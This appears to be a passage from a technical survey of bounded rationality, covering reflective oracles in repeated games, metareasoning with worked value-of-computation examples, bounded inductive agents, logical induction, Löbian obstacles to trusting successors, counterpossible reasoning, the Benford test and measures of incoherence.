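A program can find consistent answers to a finite set of questions. Suppose there are n questions, the programs they concern ask only questions from the same set, and each program consults the oracle at most B times. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria provide the oracle's answers. Ten questions with up to three consultations each require a game with 70 players. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the answers, but no known method is efficient for all games.

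No program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. But Jan Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the oracle's answers. Nobody can tell at any given stage how close the current approximation is, which is also true of the coherent credences that a program reaches only in the limit.

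*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to study players who have to learn about each other. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game come to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium if everyone's initial beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using. Finding a set of strategies that makes this possible is difficult because the players' best responses to their beliefs about the set must also belong to it.

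Wyeth and colleagues describe a small closed set of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate. The set contains every strategy that cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. It is closed because the best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. However, it covers only one known game and very few of the ways to play it. The set of all computable strategies is much richer, but it is not closed, because a best response to beliefs about all of them is not computable.

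The solution is to use the set of all strategies that a randomised program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. If a program might run forever without choosing an action, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action, so every program yields a proper strategy. A player can assign positive probability to every strategy in the set. The oracle also lets the player choose a best response to those beliefs, and that response is itself in the set. Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results about players who reason this way.

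- In a known repeated game, players who choose best responses to such beliefs eventually play almost as if they were in a near-equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.
- In an unknown game, where players may not even know at first that other players exist, the probability that each is playing close to a best response approaches 1. These players use *Thompson sampling*, which means that they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true.

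The second result needs Thompson sampling because a player who always chose the best response to its beliefs might consider exploration too risky and never discover its mistake.

Earlier theorems had suggested that a rich solution was impossible. In one of them, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games whose payoffs include small random amounts. A rational player in Matching Pennies randomises only if it expects exactly the same payoff from both actions, and the random amounts almost always prevent an exact tie. The players therefore don't randomise, so either they fail to predict each other or at least one of them misses a chance to exploit what it predicts. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their payoffs are computable and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to produce exact ties. This reply works for the oracle itself, but its implications are less clear for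 a player with only an approximation to the oracle, because that player's ties will also be approximate.

Their results also apply to an agent that predicts itself. An agent normally plans by working through its possible future actions, and the computation this takes grows quickly. *Self-AIXI*, an idealised agent proposed in 2023, instead chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones the same way it predicts its surroundings. For its predictions to be consistent, the strategies it considers possible for itself must include the one it actually follows. Earlier work on Self-AIXI had assumed this without finding a set of strategies for which it holds, and the oracle-based set is one.

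Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle critical, and admit that it is hard to justify for separate players. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for a self-predicting agent, which uses one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. Real agents have to stop modelling each other after finitely many steps, and Wyeth and colleagues regard the oracle as one possible model of how this process ends. But an agent that approximates a limit-computable oracle can't use the theory to work out how many more steps are worth taking.

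## Deciding how much to compute

A reasoner with several unresolved layers of uncertainty has to choose which one to work on, if any, and when to stop thinking and act. According to the theory of metareasoning, it should carry out a piece of reasoning only if the improvement to its decision outweighs the time and computation used. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to 1968, when Matheson proposed it, drawing on the economics of information, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in work published between 1988 and 1991.

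### The value of one more result

The *value of computation* is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from one more piece of reasoning, before deducting its cost. If the reasoner will act as soon as it has the result, then:

value of a computation = expected payoff of the action it would choose after seeing the result − expected payoff of the best action now.

For a coherent reasoner this is never negative, and it is 0 unless some possible result would change what the reasoner does.

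Suppose an engineer can accept a bet that wins her 10 if a program runs without error (A) and loses her 10 if it doesn't. Refusing pays 0. A depends on whether the program's main component is reliable (B), with P(A|B) = 0.9, P(A|not B) = 0.2 and P(B) = 0.5. Her credence in A is therefore 0.55, and betting immediately has an expected value of 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1.

If she resolves B first and it is true, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If B is false, the bet is worth −6, so she refuses it and gets 0. Her expected payoff rises to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, a gain of 3.

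B in turn depends on whether a software library is correct (C), with P(B|C) = 0.9, P(B|not C) = 0.1 and P(C) = 0.5. C affects the probability of A only through B. If she learns that C is true, her credence in A rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83 and the bet is worth 6.6. If she learns that C is false, her credence falls to 0.27 and she refuses the bet.

| Resolved first | Credence in A if the fact is true | Credence in A if it is false | Expected payoff | Gain |
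|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 1 | – |
| C | 0.83 | 0.27 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| A itself | 1 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If she can resolve only one of B and C, she should choose C, the deeper fact, when the computing resources it needs are worth less than 2.3 and at least 0.7 less than those B needs. If the resources are worth 2 for B and 0.5 for C, resolving B leaves a net gain of 1 and resolving C leaves 1.8. If those for B are worth only 1, its net gain rises to 2 and she should resolve B. If they are worth 3.5 for B and 2.5 for C, she should resolve neither.

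Resolving C also changes the value of resolving B. If C turns out true, resolving B would raise her expected payoff from 6.6 to 7.2, and if C turns out false, from 0 to 0.8. Either gain is less than the 2 she would give up to resolve B, so she should stop. This matters for chained claims such as "g(f(7)) = 1", where the reasoner has to run f before it can run g on the result. The computation needed to resolve the upper fact then includes the computation for the deeper one, and the reasoner can reconsider after running f whether to run g.

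Suppose the chain continues below C, with each link as strong as the one between B and C and each fact equally likely to be true or false. Resolving the next fact down is worth 1.74, and resolving the ninth fact below A is worth only about 0.09. Resolving the tenth, or any fact below it, is worth nothing. It would still shift her credence in A, by less the deeper the fact is, but her credence would stay above 0.5 and she would bet either way.

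### Stopping too early

These gains assume that the engineer acts after one computation. The definition that *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) takes from Russell and Wefald subtracts a penalty for the computation and assumes that the reasoner continues optimally afterward, which may mean computing more. The resulting value is much harder to calculate because it depends on every later choice. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the problem by having their reasoner compare single steps instead of plans and value each step as if it were the last.

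The second of these, the *single-step assumption*, fails when a result is useful only in combination with another, as many results in deep compounds are. Suppose the same bet is on "f(7) and f(8) are both even or both odd", and the reasoner thinks each output is equally likely to be even or odd, whatever the other is. Running f on either input alone leaves its credence at 0.5, so each run has a single-step value of 0. Running both settles the bet and raises the expected payoff from 0 to 5. If each run costs 1, the reasoner should do both for a net gain of 3, but under the single-step rule it would do neither.

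Hay and colleagues prove that, compared with the optimal policy, the rule may stop computing too early but never too late. Russell and Wefald themselves showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the assumption is untenable in general. But their Othello program, which used it, soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues prove that if every computation costs c, the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by c. For the engineer, complete knowledge is worth 4.5, so at a cost of 0.5 per computation she should expect to do no more than nine. The actual number may be higher. In their example, the reasoner compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and it can simulate the second as often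 as it likes. Successes and failures may keep cancelling out, leaving it as unsure as when it started and with the same reason to continue. The total cost of an optimal reasoner's computations can therefore exceed what the decision was worth, because past costs don't affect the value of the next simulation.

Hay and colleagues also show that a reasoner can't always find the best computation by giving each one a fixed score and choosing the highest, because the best choice can depend on options that the computation reveals nothing about. In another example, one option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, a second is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and a third has a known value. The reasoner can find out the value of either of the first two, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from its total. If the third option is worth 0, the reasoner should start by investigating the first. If the third is worth 1, it should start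 with the second, because it now has something better to switch to if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25.

Hay and colleagues' compromise is the *blinkered policy*, which considers any number of computations but only about one action at a time. It would find the plan to run f on both 7 and 8, since both runs concern the same bet. In a test with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the single-step rule. But it requires each computation to bear on only one action, and nested claims often share facts. If several of the engineer's projects use the same library, resolving C bears on all of them.

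### When choosing computations costs too much

Choosing computations well is itself a computation, and it can be harder than the original problem. Hay and colleagues calculate how hard it is in a simple case, where the reasoner chooses between a known payoff and an option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, the optimal policy uses at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01. Working out that policy takes time proportional to 1/c², so dividing c by ten makes the planning take about a hundred times longer. Optimal planning is therefore most practical when c is large or the decision is critical.

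Later work mostly looks for approximations that take less computation. *Learning to Select Computations* starts from the fact that the value of a computation lies between its single-step value and the value of perfect information, which are 0 and 5 for running f on 7 in the bet above. A learning algorithm then learns from practice how to use such quantities to choose computations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that earlier work either dealt with one-off choices or treated longer plans as one-off choices. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) observes that most recent studies still used greedy or approximate solutions or kept to small problems, and offers methods for substantially larger ones. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to reasoning by language models, which also face some questions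 that need little thought and others that need a lot.

A more basic difficulty is that all these calculations use probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, and a bounded reasoner's probabilities can't be expected to be coherent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) finds that in many theories of bounded rationality, agents nevertheless model unfinished computations with ordinary probabilities. Incoherence can distort the estimated value of a computation. Suppose the engineer's credence in A is 0.4 instead of 0.55, but her other numbers are the same. She would refuse the bet for now, so resolving B would seem to gain her 4. But averaging 0.9 and 0.2 would correct her credence to 0.55 and make the bet worth 1 without resolving anything, so a quarter of the apparent gain comes from her incoherence.

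### Deciding how to decide

The engineer also took some time to work out the values of B and C. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide resources between metareasoning and the reasoning it directs, but choosing that division is another decision that might deserve thought. If we can't assume that the engineer chooses the best action without computing, it seems inconsistent to assume that she chooses the best way to compute, or the best way to choose how to compute, and so on.

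Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether a model can include this whole regress without contradiction. In one example, an agent can choose either $100 or an amount that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows the rule but not what it implies, so it regards both $0 and $200 as possible.

Lipman builds the agent's options in levels. Level 0 contains the two actions. Level 1 adds procedures that compute something about the number before choosing. The agent may not know how much effort these procedures take or whether its calculator can handle them. Level 2 adds procedures for investigating that uncertainty, such as consulting a book of algorithms, and these bring further uncertainty. The hierarchy *closes* when it contains every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and describes the agent's uncertainty about each of those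 ways.

Putting all the finite levels together is not generally enough. A procedure could do a computation from the first level, then one that first becomes possible at the second, then one that first becomes possible at the third, and so on forever. This procedure belongs to no finite level, although an agent with all the levels available could choose it. Limiting the number of steps doesn't necessarily help. If a computation has infinitely many possible results, each result could lead to a computation from a different level, so even a two-step procedure could belong to no finite level.

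Lipman gives two sets of conditions under which the finite levels do close the hierarchy:

- No new uncertainty appears after some finite level. Lipman considers this much too strong, since it assumes away most of the agent's limitations.
- Each computation has finitely many possible results and uses information from a limited, finite number of levels, and no procedure takes more than some fixed number of steps.

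Without these conditions, the construction has to continue past all the finite levels, with a level above them, another above that, and so on through the infinite numbers that set theorists call *transfinite ordinals*. Lipman proves that it always closes eventually if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many levels one computation can draw on. It closes because some stage is too high to reach by combining levels within that limit.

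At that point the model includes everything the agent could do to improve its choice, so we can consistently assume it picks the option it perceives as best. This answers the objection that theories of optimal computation contradict themselves. A finite machine with a deadline plausibly meets the second set of conditions, so its hierarchy would close without the transfinite levels.

But the machine can't use the result to decide what to compute. The modeller, not the agent, builds the hierarchy, and even the simpler version has infinitely many levels. The proof doesn't show how to construct the final model from the facts of a problem. It takes the agent's perceptions as given, and they may be badly wrong. The machine also can't safely cut the hierarchy off at a convenient level, because Lipman doesn't assume that the agent's view of longer and longer procedures approaches its view of the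 endless one. The engineer's doubts faded with depth because of the particular numbers in her chain, and nothing in this model makes doubts about procedures fade. Lipman also notes that some uncertainty always remains, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) derives the states an agent considers possible from its preferences. This lets an observer infer the agent's perceptions but doesn't improve them. Another response is to have a designer solve the problem. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) develop the standard of *bounded optimality*, which a program meets if no other program its machine could run would do better. Such a program needn't justify its own way of deciding, but it is generally hard to find, and the designer is a bounded reasoner too.

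### Learning which advice pays

A reasoner that faces many decisions can learn from the results of its computations which ones are worthwhile. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes such reasoners. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite list of options, estimates the reward for its choice and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never has to work out what rewards the other options would have given.

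The agent uses *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward for it every round. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements.

- Its average estimate doesn't exceed its average reward in the limit.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the hypothesis's rewards must fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

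Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction.

1. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at 0 and receives a small allowance each round.
2. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller.
3. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate.
4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Suppose that in round n the agent can take either a guaranteed 0.3 or a ticket that pays 1 if g(f(n)) = 1, which happens 40% of the time in no pattern the agent can detect. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.9 loses 0.5 on average each time it wins with a full bid, so it soon runs out of money. A hypothesis that promises 0.39 gains 0.01 on average and can keep bidding. The agent therefore learns to take the ticket without knowing anything about f or g.

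The promises prevent unfair comparisons. If the agent judged hypotheses only by their average rewards, a good one could look bad because the agent happened to test it in rounds where every option gave little reward. A hypothesis that makes promises can lower its promise in such rounds.

The allowances make both requirements achievable. Each hypothesis's total allowance is infinite, so a hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate can eventually accumulate enough to win. The average allowance paid out per round goes to 0, so the overestimates it funds also average out to 0.

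The same method could choose between layers. Suppose the engineer's bet comes up repeatedly for new programs, and her options include "resolve B, then decide" at a cost of 2 and "resolve C, then decide" at a cost of 0.5. Their average payoffs after costs are 2 and 2.8, compared with 1 for betting at once. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent of this kind would learn to earn the equivalent of at least 2.8 per round, provided that the payoffs of resolving C have a stable average and no pattern the agent can detect. It would not have to calculate the value of any computation. But only the present round's reward counts in this theory, so a computation gets no credit for results that would be useful later.

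Oesterheld and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantees. Suppose an efficient program can identify an option and a minimum reward for choosing it. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of those minimums. If the option's rewards instead look random around efficiently computable averages, the agent does at least as well as those averages in the limit. Against another agent of the same kind, the first guarantee ensures only what a player could get from one fixed action against the worst possible opponent. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory doesn't imply that they will.

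The first guarantee also covers a decision problem that a logically omniscient agent can't solve. One option gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option an omniscient agent chose, it would know that the other gave a higher reward. The inductive agent learns that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes it, and comes to choose the first in nearly every round. Logical induction, a purely predictive method, doesn't provide this directly, because choosing by its expected values would require estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

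The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it evaluates. Without the extra time, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. The extra time is a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

A limiting average allows any finite number of bad decisions, and even infinitely many if they become rare enough. Learning can also be very slow. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the allowance of hypothesis i in round n is 1/(n × i²). If the agent's current estimate is 0.4, the 1,000th hypothesis must accumulate more than 0.4 in allowance before it can win for the first time, which takes over 10^170,000 rounds. Replacing n with its square root would reduce the wait to about 40 billion rounds, but the agent could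 overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify the best use of ten hours of computing for an arbitrary problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture. An engineer who faces her bet only once must still compare gains of 3 and 2.3 with their costs, using conditional probabilities she may not have had time to check.

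## What research is needed for reliability

An engineer who can bet only once would want some assurance about the credence she bets on. To be reliable for deeply nested claims, a method would need a known bound on its error after a given amount of computation, including how that bound grows with depth. It would also have to detect when the parts of a claim depend on one another and determine how much to trust a reasoner with more computing time. It would have to do all this for compound, chained and higher-order claims. None of the methods described so far meets every requirement, but each requirement has a partial result to build on.

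### Error limits for a single claim

It isn't obvious how to define an error limit for a single claim. The claim "g(f(7)) = 1" is either true or false, so a credence of 0.4 is off by 0.4 or 0.6, however good the reasoning behind it. A useful limit has to compare the reasoner's credence with something other than the truth, such as the best credence any program could have reached in the same time.

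Demski and Garrabrant describe a guarantee of roughly this kind. A reasoner divides its trust among a set of experts and uses Bayes' rule to shift trust towards those that predict well. Each prediction's loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. If an expert starts with 1/1,024 of the trust, the reasoner's total loss never exceeds that expert's by more than 10 bits. This bound holds from the first prediction onwards, so over 1,000 predictions the reasoner's average loss exceeds the expert's by at most 0.01 bits per prediction.

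However, the reasoner could lose all 10 bits on one claim by giving the truth a probability 1,024 times smaller than the expert did. It also can't adjust its trust in the experts until it learns each answer, and the answers to deep chains arrive late or never. Demski and Garrabrant add that if none of the experts is right, the reasoner's trust may swing between them forever and its probabilities may be badly calibrated.

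Kosoy's optimal estimators are about as accurate as any polynomial-time program can be, but only on average and for large inputs. Researchers still need a proven limit on the error for a single claim before its answer is known, at least for programs known to finish within a certain time.

### Error growth and hidden dependence

For simple chains, we can work out how errors grow. Suppose every link has the same gap d between its two conditional probabilities, which was 0.7 in the snake report. Suppose also that the reasoner knows the probability of the bottom claim, and that each conditional probability it uses is within e of the one that a better-informed reasoner would use. Then its error at the top of a chain of n links is at most

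e × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)).

With d = 0.7 and e = 0.03, this bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the chain. With a gap of 1, the bound is n × e, which reaches 0.3 after ten links and exceeds 1 after 34, which makes it useless.

Finding e is difficult because the conditional probabilities in a chain of unresolved programs are themselves estimates of logical facts, and the reasoner has no general way to limit their error. For long computations, the closest result is the error limit that Wu and colleagues conjecture for wide networks, but it covers networks with random weights, not programs written for a purpose. For compound claims, the general limits on a conjunction's probability become too wide to use after a few uncertain layers. For higher-order claims, logical inductors eventually get any fixed number of layers right, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

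Limits for compound claims would be much tighter if the reasoner could rule out hidden dependence. The no-coincidence conjecture would guarantee that a short explanation exists for certain extreme coincidences, but a bounded reasoner needs to know what it can conclude when an hour's search finds nothing. Sampling can sometimes support a conclusion. If two programs fail together on more than 1 in 1,000 of their inputs, the chance that 10,000 random runs miss every joint failure is less than 1 in 20,000. But "f(7) and f(8) are both even" concerns two particular outputs, so there is no population of inputs to sample. A comparable result for reading code would state how large a dependence a search of a given length could miss.

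### Trusting a reasoner with more time

A reasoner with limited computing resources often has to rely on one with more, whose work it can't repeat. Soares and Fallenstein call the general problem *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. They write that engineers could verify a military drone's rules of engagement with existing techniques, but an AI general that has to run an entire war may invent strategies nobody foresaw.

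When people need very high confidence, as with autopilot software, they often use formal proof. An agent that relied on proof would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that a smarter successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. Löb's theorem blocks this argument. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. Suppose the successor takes only actions that it has proved safe, using the same formal system as its parent. To approve the successor in advance, the parent would have to prove, for each action, "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. A parent with a stronger formal system could approve a successor with a weaker one, but then each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than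 the last.

Soares and Fallenstein report that many of these obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. Logical inductors avoid them in one case, since they come to trust their own later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this self-trust subtle enough to deserve its own paper. The guarantee does not extend to trusting a different program with a larger computing budget, and it sets no limit on how long the trust takes to develop. A reasoner could instead check the larger program's record on claims the reasoner can resolve itself. But those will mostly be shallow claims, and a good record on them may not carry over to deep ones.

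### Published questions and later answers

Soares and Fallenstein listed technical problems in 2014, Garrabrant and colleagues listed four open questions in 2016, and Demski and Garrabrant surveyed the subject in 2019. Later work has partly answered several of the questions relevant to nesting.

| Question | Listed in | Partial answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can a limited reasoner approximate coherent probabilities? | 2014 | Logical inductors become coherent in the limit | Accuracy by a stated time |
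| What starting probabilities should it give to sentences? | 2014 | Logical inductors keep some doubt about every sentence that the theory can't settle | Good early estimates |
| How can it trust smarter reasoners? | 2014, 2019 | Logical inductors trust their own later prices | Trust in other programs |
| How can it concentrate on claims that matter for a decision? | 2016 | Oesterheld and colleagues' agents learn which advice pays | Decisions it faces only once |
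| How can it run efficiently? | 2016 | Wu and colleagues' method beats sampling on some random networks | Trained networks and ordinary programs |
| How can agents that model each other include the truth among their hypotheses? | 2019 | Wyeth and colleagues' players share a reflective oracle | Players with no common oracle |

Another question from 2016 is how a reasoner should use *old evidence* to judge a new theory. Astronomers knew for generations that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's equations. When Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy, they rightly counted this in the theory's favour. An ideal Bayesian reasoner never faces this problem, because it considers every hypothesis from the start and learns all it can from each observation as it arrives. A bounded reasoner that has already seen fifty outputs of f may think of a new explanation for them tomorrow, and those outputs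 should then count as evidence for it. Logical inductors do reuse old data in this way, but they find new theories only by trying every efficient method of detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a weak solution because it does not satisfactorily explain how to invent a theory.

Logical induction also comes closest to a single method for all three kinds of depth, since it can assign a probability to any sentence, but it has no way to direct its computation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another algorithm could direct it, using a partly trained inductor to identify which facts are probably related. They call this idea purely speculative. They also propose an experiment that would use a narrow domain and only very fast traders, and find approximately stable prices with standard optimisation methods. Whether the result would respect logical patterns in practice is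 an empirical question.

### What g would have returned

A *counterpossible question* is a question about what would follow if a logically false claim were true. Suppose the reasoner has run f and found that f(7) = 3. It may want to know what g would have returned if f had returned 4, perhaps to decide whether a bug in f could have caused a later failure. If g uses only the digit it receives, the reasoner can find out by running g on 4, which doesn't require assuming anything impossible.

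The question becomes harder if g depends on f in some other way. Suppose g computes f(7) itself and returns 1 if the result matches g's input, and 0 otherwise. Running g on 4 gives 0, because f(7) is 3. But if f(7) had been 4, g would have returned 1. The reasoner has to decide whether to change only the digit passed to g or every place where f(7) appears. It is even less clear what to do if g contains a different program that always agrees with f. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty about copies of an agent. If we suppose the agent acts differently, it is unclear whether we should also change a copy written in another programming language, or a program that agrees with the agent only 98% of the time.

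Ordinary logic doesn't help, because a false claim implies everything. Once f(7) = 3 is a theorem, so are "if f(7) = 4, then g(f(7)) = 1" and "if f(7) = 4, then g(f(7)) = 0". Conditional probability fails too. Once the reasoner has refuted "f(7) = 4", any probability conditional on it is 0 ÷ 0, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, is undefined.

Before the refutation, the ratio is defined but may be a poor guide. Suppose a logical inductor prices "f(7) = 4" at 0.001 and "f(7) = 4 and g(4) = 1" at 0.0007, which gives a conditional price of 0.7. An error of only 0.0005 in the second price could lower the ratio to 0.2 or raise it to its cap of 1. The inductor's guarantees limit the errors in prices, so they give little assurance about the ratio of two prices that are both close to 0.

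Mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. In 1993, a mathematician could have explained that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. The theorem was proved in 1994, so classical logic now also allows the answer that 1 would equal 2, but the first answer still seems more reasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem showing that a logical inductor would have sensible beliefs about such questions, but they expect it to when a proof takes a long time to arrive, because the inductor has to treat the false claim as possible until then.

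A reasoner that needs only a credence in "g(f(7)) = 1" can avoid counterpossible questions by assigning credences to joint claims. An agent that chooses between actions can't avoid them as easily, because it will take only one action and may be able to predict which. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and knows its own program. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

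1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and a false claim implies anything.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can itself be turned into a formal proof.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

Thinking for longer does not correct this mistake, because the agent's own choice makes the misleading sentence true.

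Demski and Garrabrant find problems with the most obvious repairs. Looking for the shortest proof about its actions would lead an agent to the $10 in this simple case, but misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the surroundings become harder to predict, whereas useful proofs do. The agent could also allow for uncertainty about its own hardware, so that no action has probability 0. It might then reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, expect disaster from turning right, and always turn left for that bad reason.

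A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at times it can't predict, so that it can learn from experience what its actions lead to. But a rare, unpredictable action may have different results from a habit. For example, a security guard who steals once at random may escape notice, but an employer who can read the guard's character would never hire a habitual thief. Experiments also can't settle claims about f, since no experiment will make f(7) equal 4.

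Other proposals change what the reasoner holds fixed. Standard causal reasoning changes an agent's action and holds fixed everything outside the agent's physical influence. Soares and Fallenstein object that when two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma, this reasoning leads each to defect as if the other might act differently. They also describe agents that read each other's source code and cooperate based on what they can prove about each other. *Updateless decision theory*, proposed by Wei Dai, has the agent follow whatever plan would have seemed best before it learned anything. Demski and Garrabrant think this works well when the agent can list every possibility in advance, but a bounded reasoner keeps discovering possibilities it had not considered. They list extending the theory to logical uncertainty as an open problem.

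For questions about programs, the most workable approach seems to be specifying exactly which results to replace, then running the altered computation. "What would g return if it received 4, with everything else unchanged?" has a definite answer, even in the awkward example. But this approach doesn't determine which replacement to make, and Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no uniquely correct answers.

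### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test for any method that quickly assigns probabilities to logical claims. For each number in a fast-growing sequence, the method must give the probability that the first digit is 1. The first number is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers of 3 about 7.6 trillion levels high, and its first digit will probably never be known.

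All these numbers are powers of 3, and mathematicians have proved that the first digits of powers of 3 follow *Benford's law*, under which the digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for the digit 1. A method passes if it answers within a set time limit and its probabilities approach 0.301 as n grows.

A program that always answers 0.301 would also pass, so Garrabrant and colleagues define a more general version. A method must approach the right probability on every family of claims that looks like repeated tosses of a biased coin. Such families resemble the pseudorandom ones that logical inductors learn, but the definition also limits how far the frequency of truth may stray from the family's probability p. If a fast selection rule takes k bits to write down, then among the first m cases it selects, the frequency must differ from p by less than

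c × k × √(log log m) ÷ √m,

where c is a constant for the family. Without the factor c × k, this is about 0.015 for 10,000 cases and 0.0016 for a million. The limit depends on k because a longer rule has more room to pick out coincidences.

The algorithm considers a range of possible probabilities for a claim. It checks each one against selection rules that could make it look wrong, using only claims it can already settle. In each check, it looks for a simple class of claims that includes the present one and in which the fraction of true claims is close to the proposed probability. It then chooses the probability with the best worst-case result across these checks. This algorithm provably passes the general test.

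Passing the Benford test guarantees little. Like the logical induction criterion, the test concerns only behavior in the limit. It covers only families of claims that are true with a steady frequency and no detectable pattern, and it doesn't check whether credences in related claims are consistent with each other. Nobody can grade answers to the original questions either, because the claim that the first digits in this sequence look random is a conjecture. The numbers come from very long chains of multiplications, but the test doesn't measure how the answers change with depth.

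Garrabrant and colleagues also asked whether a method could both pass the general test and converge to coherent probabilities for all sentences. Logical induction came close a year later, although its definition of patternless families uses somewhat different rules and time limits.

### Degrees of incoherence

Bounded reasoners will inevitably be incoherent, so it would help to know how incoherent they are. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, measure this by the loss an opponent can guarantee the reasoner will suffer, divided by the size of the bets. Without the division, doubling every bet would make the same credences seem twice as incoherent.

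Suppose a reasoner will pay 0.6 for a ticket on A and 0.6 for a ticket on "not A", each of which pays 1 if its claim is true. The two tickets cost 1.2 and together pay exactly 1, so the reasoner is certain to lose 0.2. Dividing this loss by the number of tickets gives a rate of incoherence of 0.1, and dividing it by the larger stake gives 0.2. For the earlier credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B", the guaranteed loss was 0.1 on three tickets, so the loss per ticket is about 0.03. That is also how far each credence would have to move to make the set coherent. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares measures based on guaranteed losses with measures based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and favours one of each kind.

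Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing the guaranteed loss by the most that one side could lose on the bets. This works badly for quantities that are really constants. If the reasoner pays anything for a ticket on a claim that is certainly false, the most it could lose is what it is certain to lose, so its rate is 1 whether it paid 0.4 or 0.001. Dividing by the number of tickets instead gives rates of 0.4 and 0.001, which seems much more sensible.

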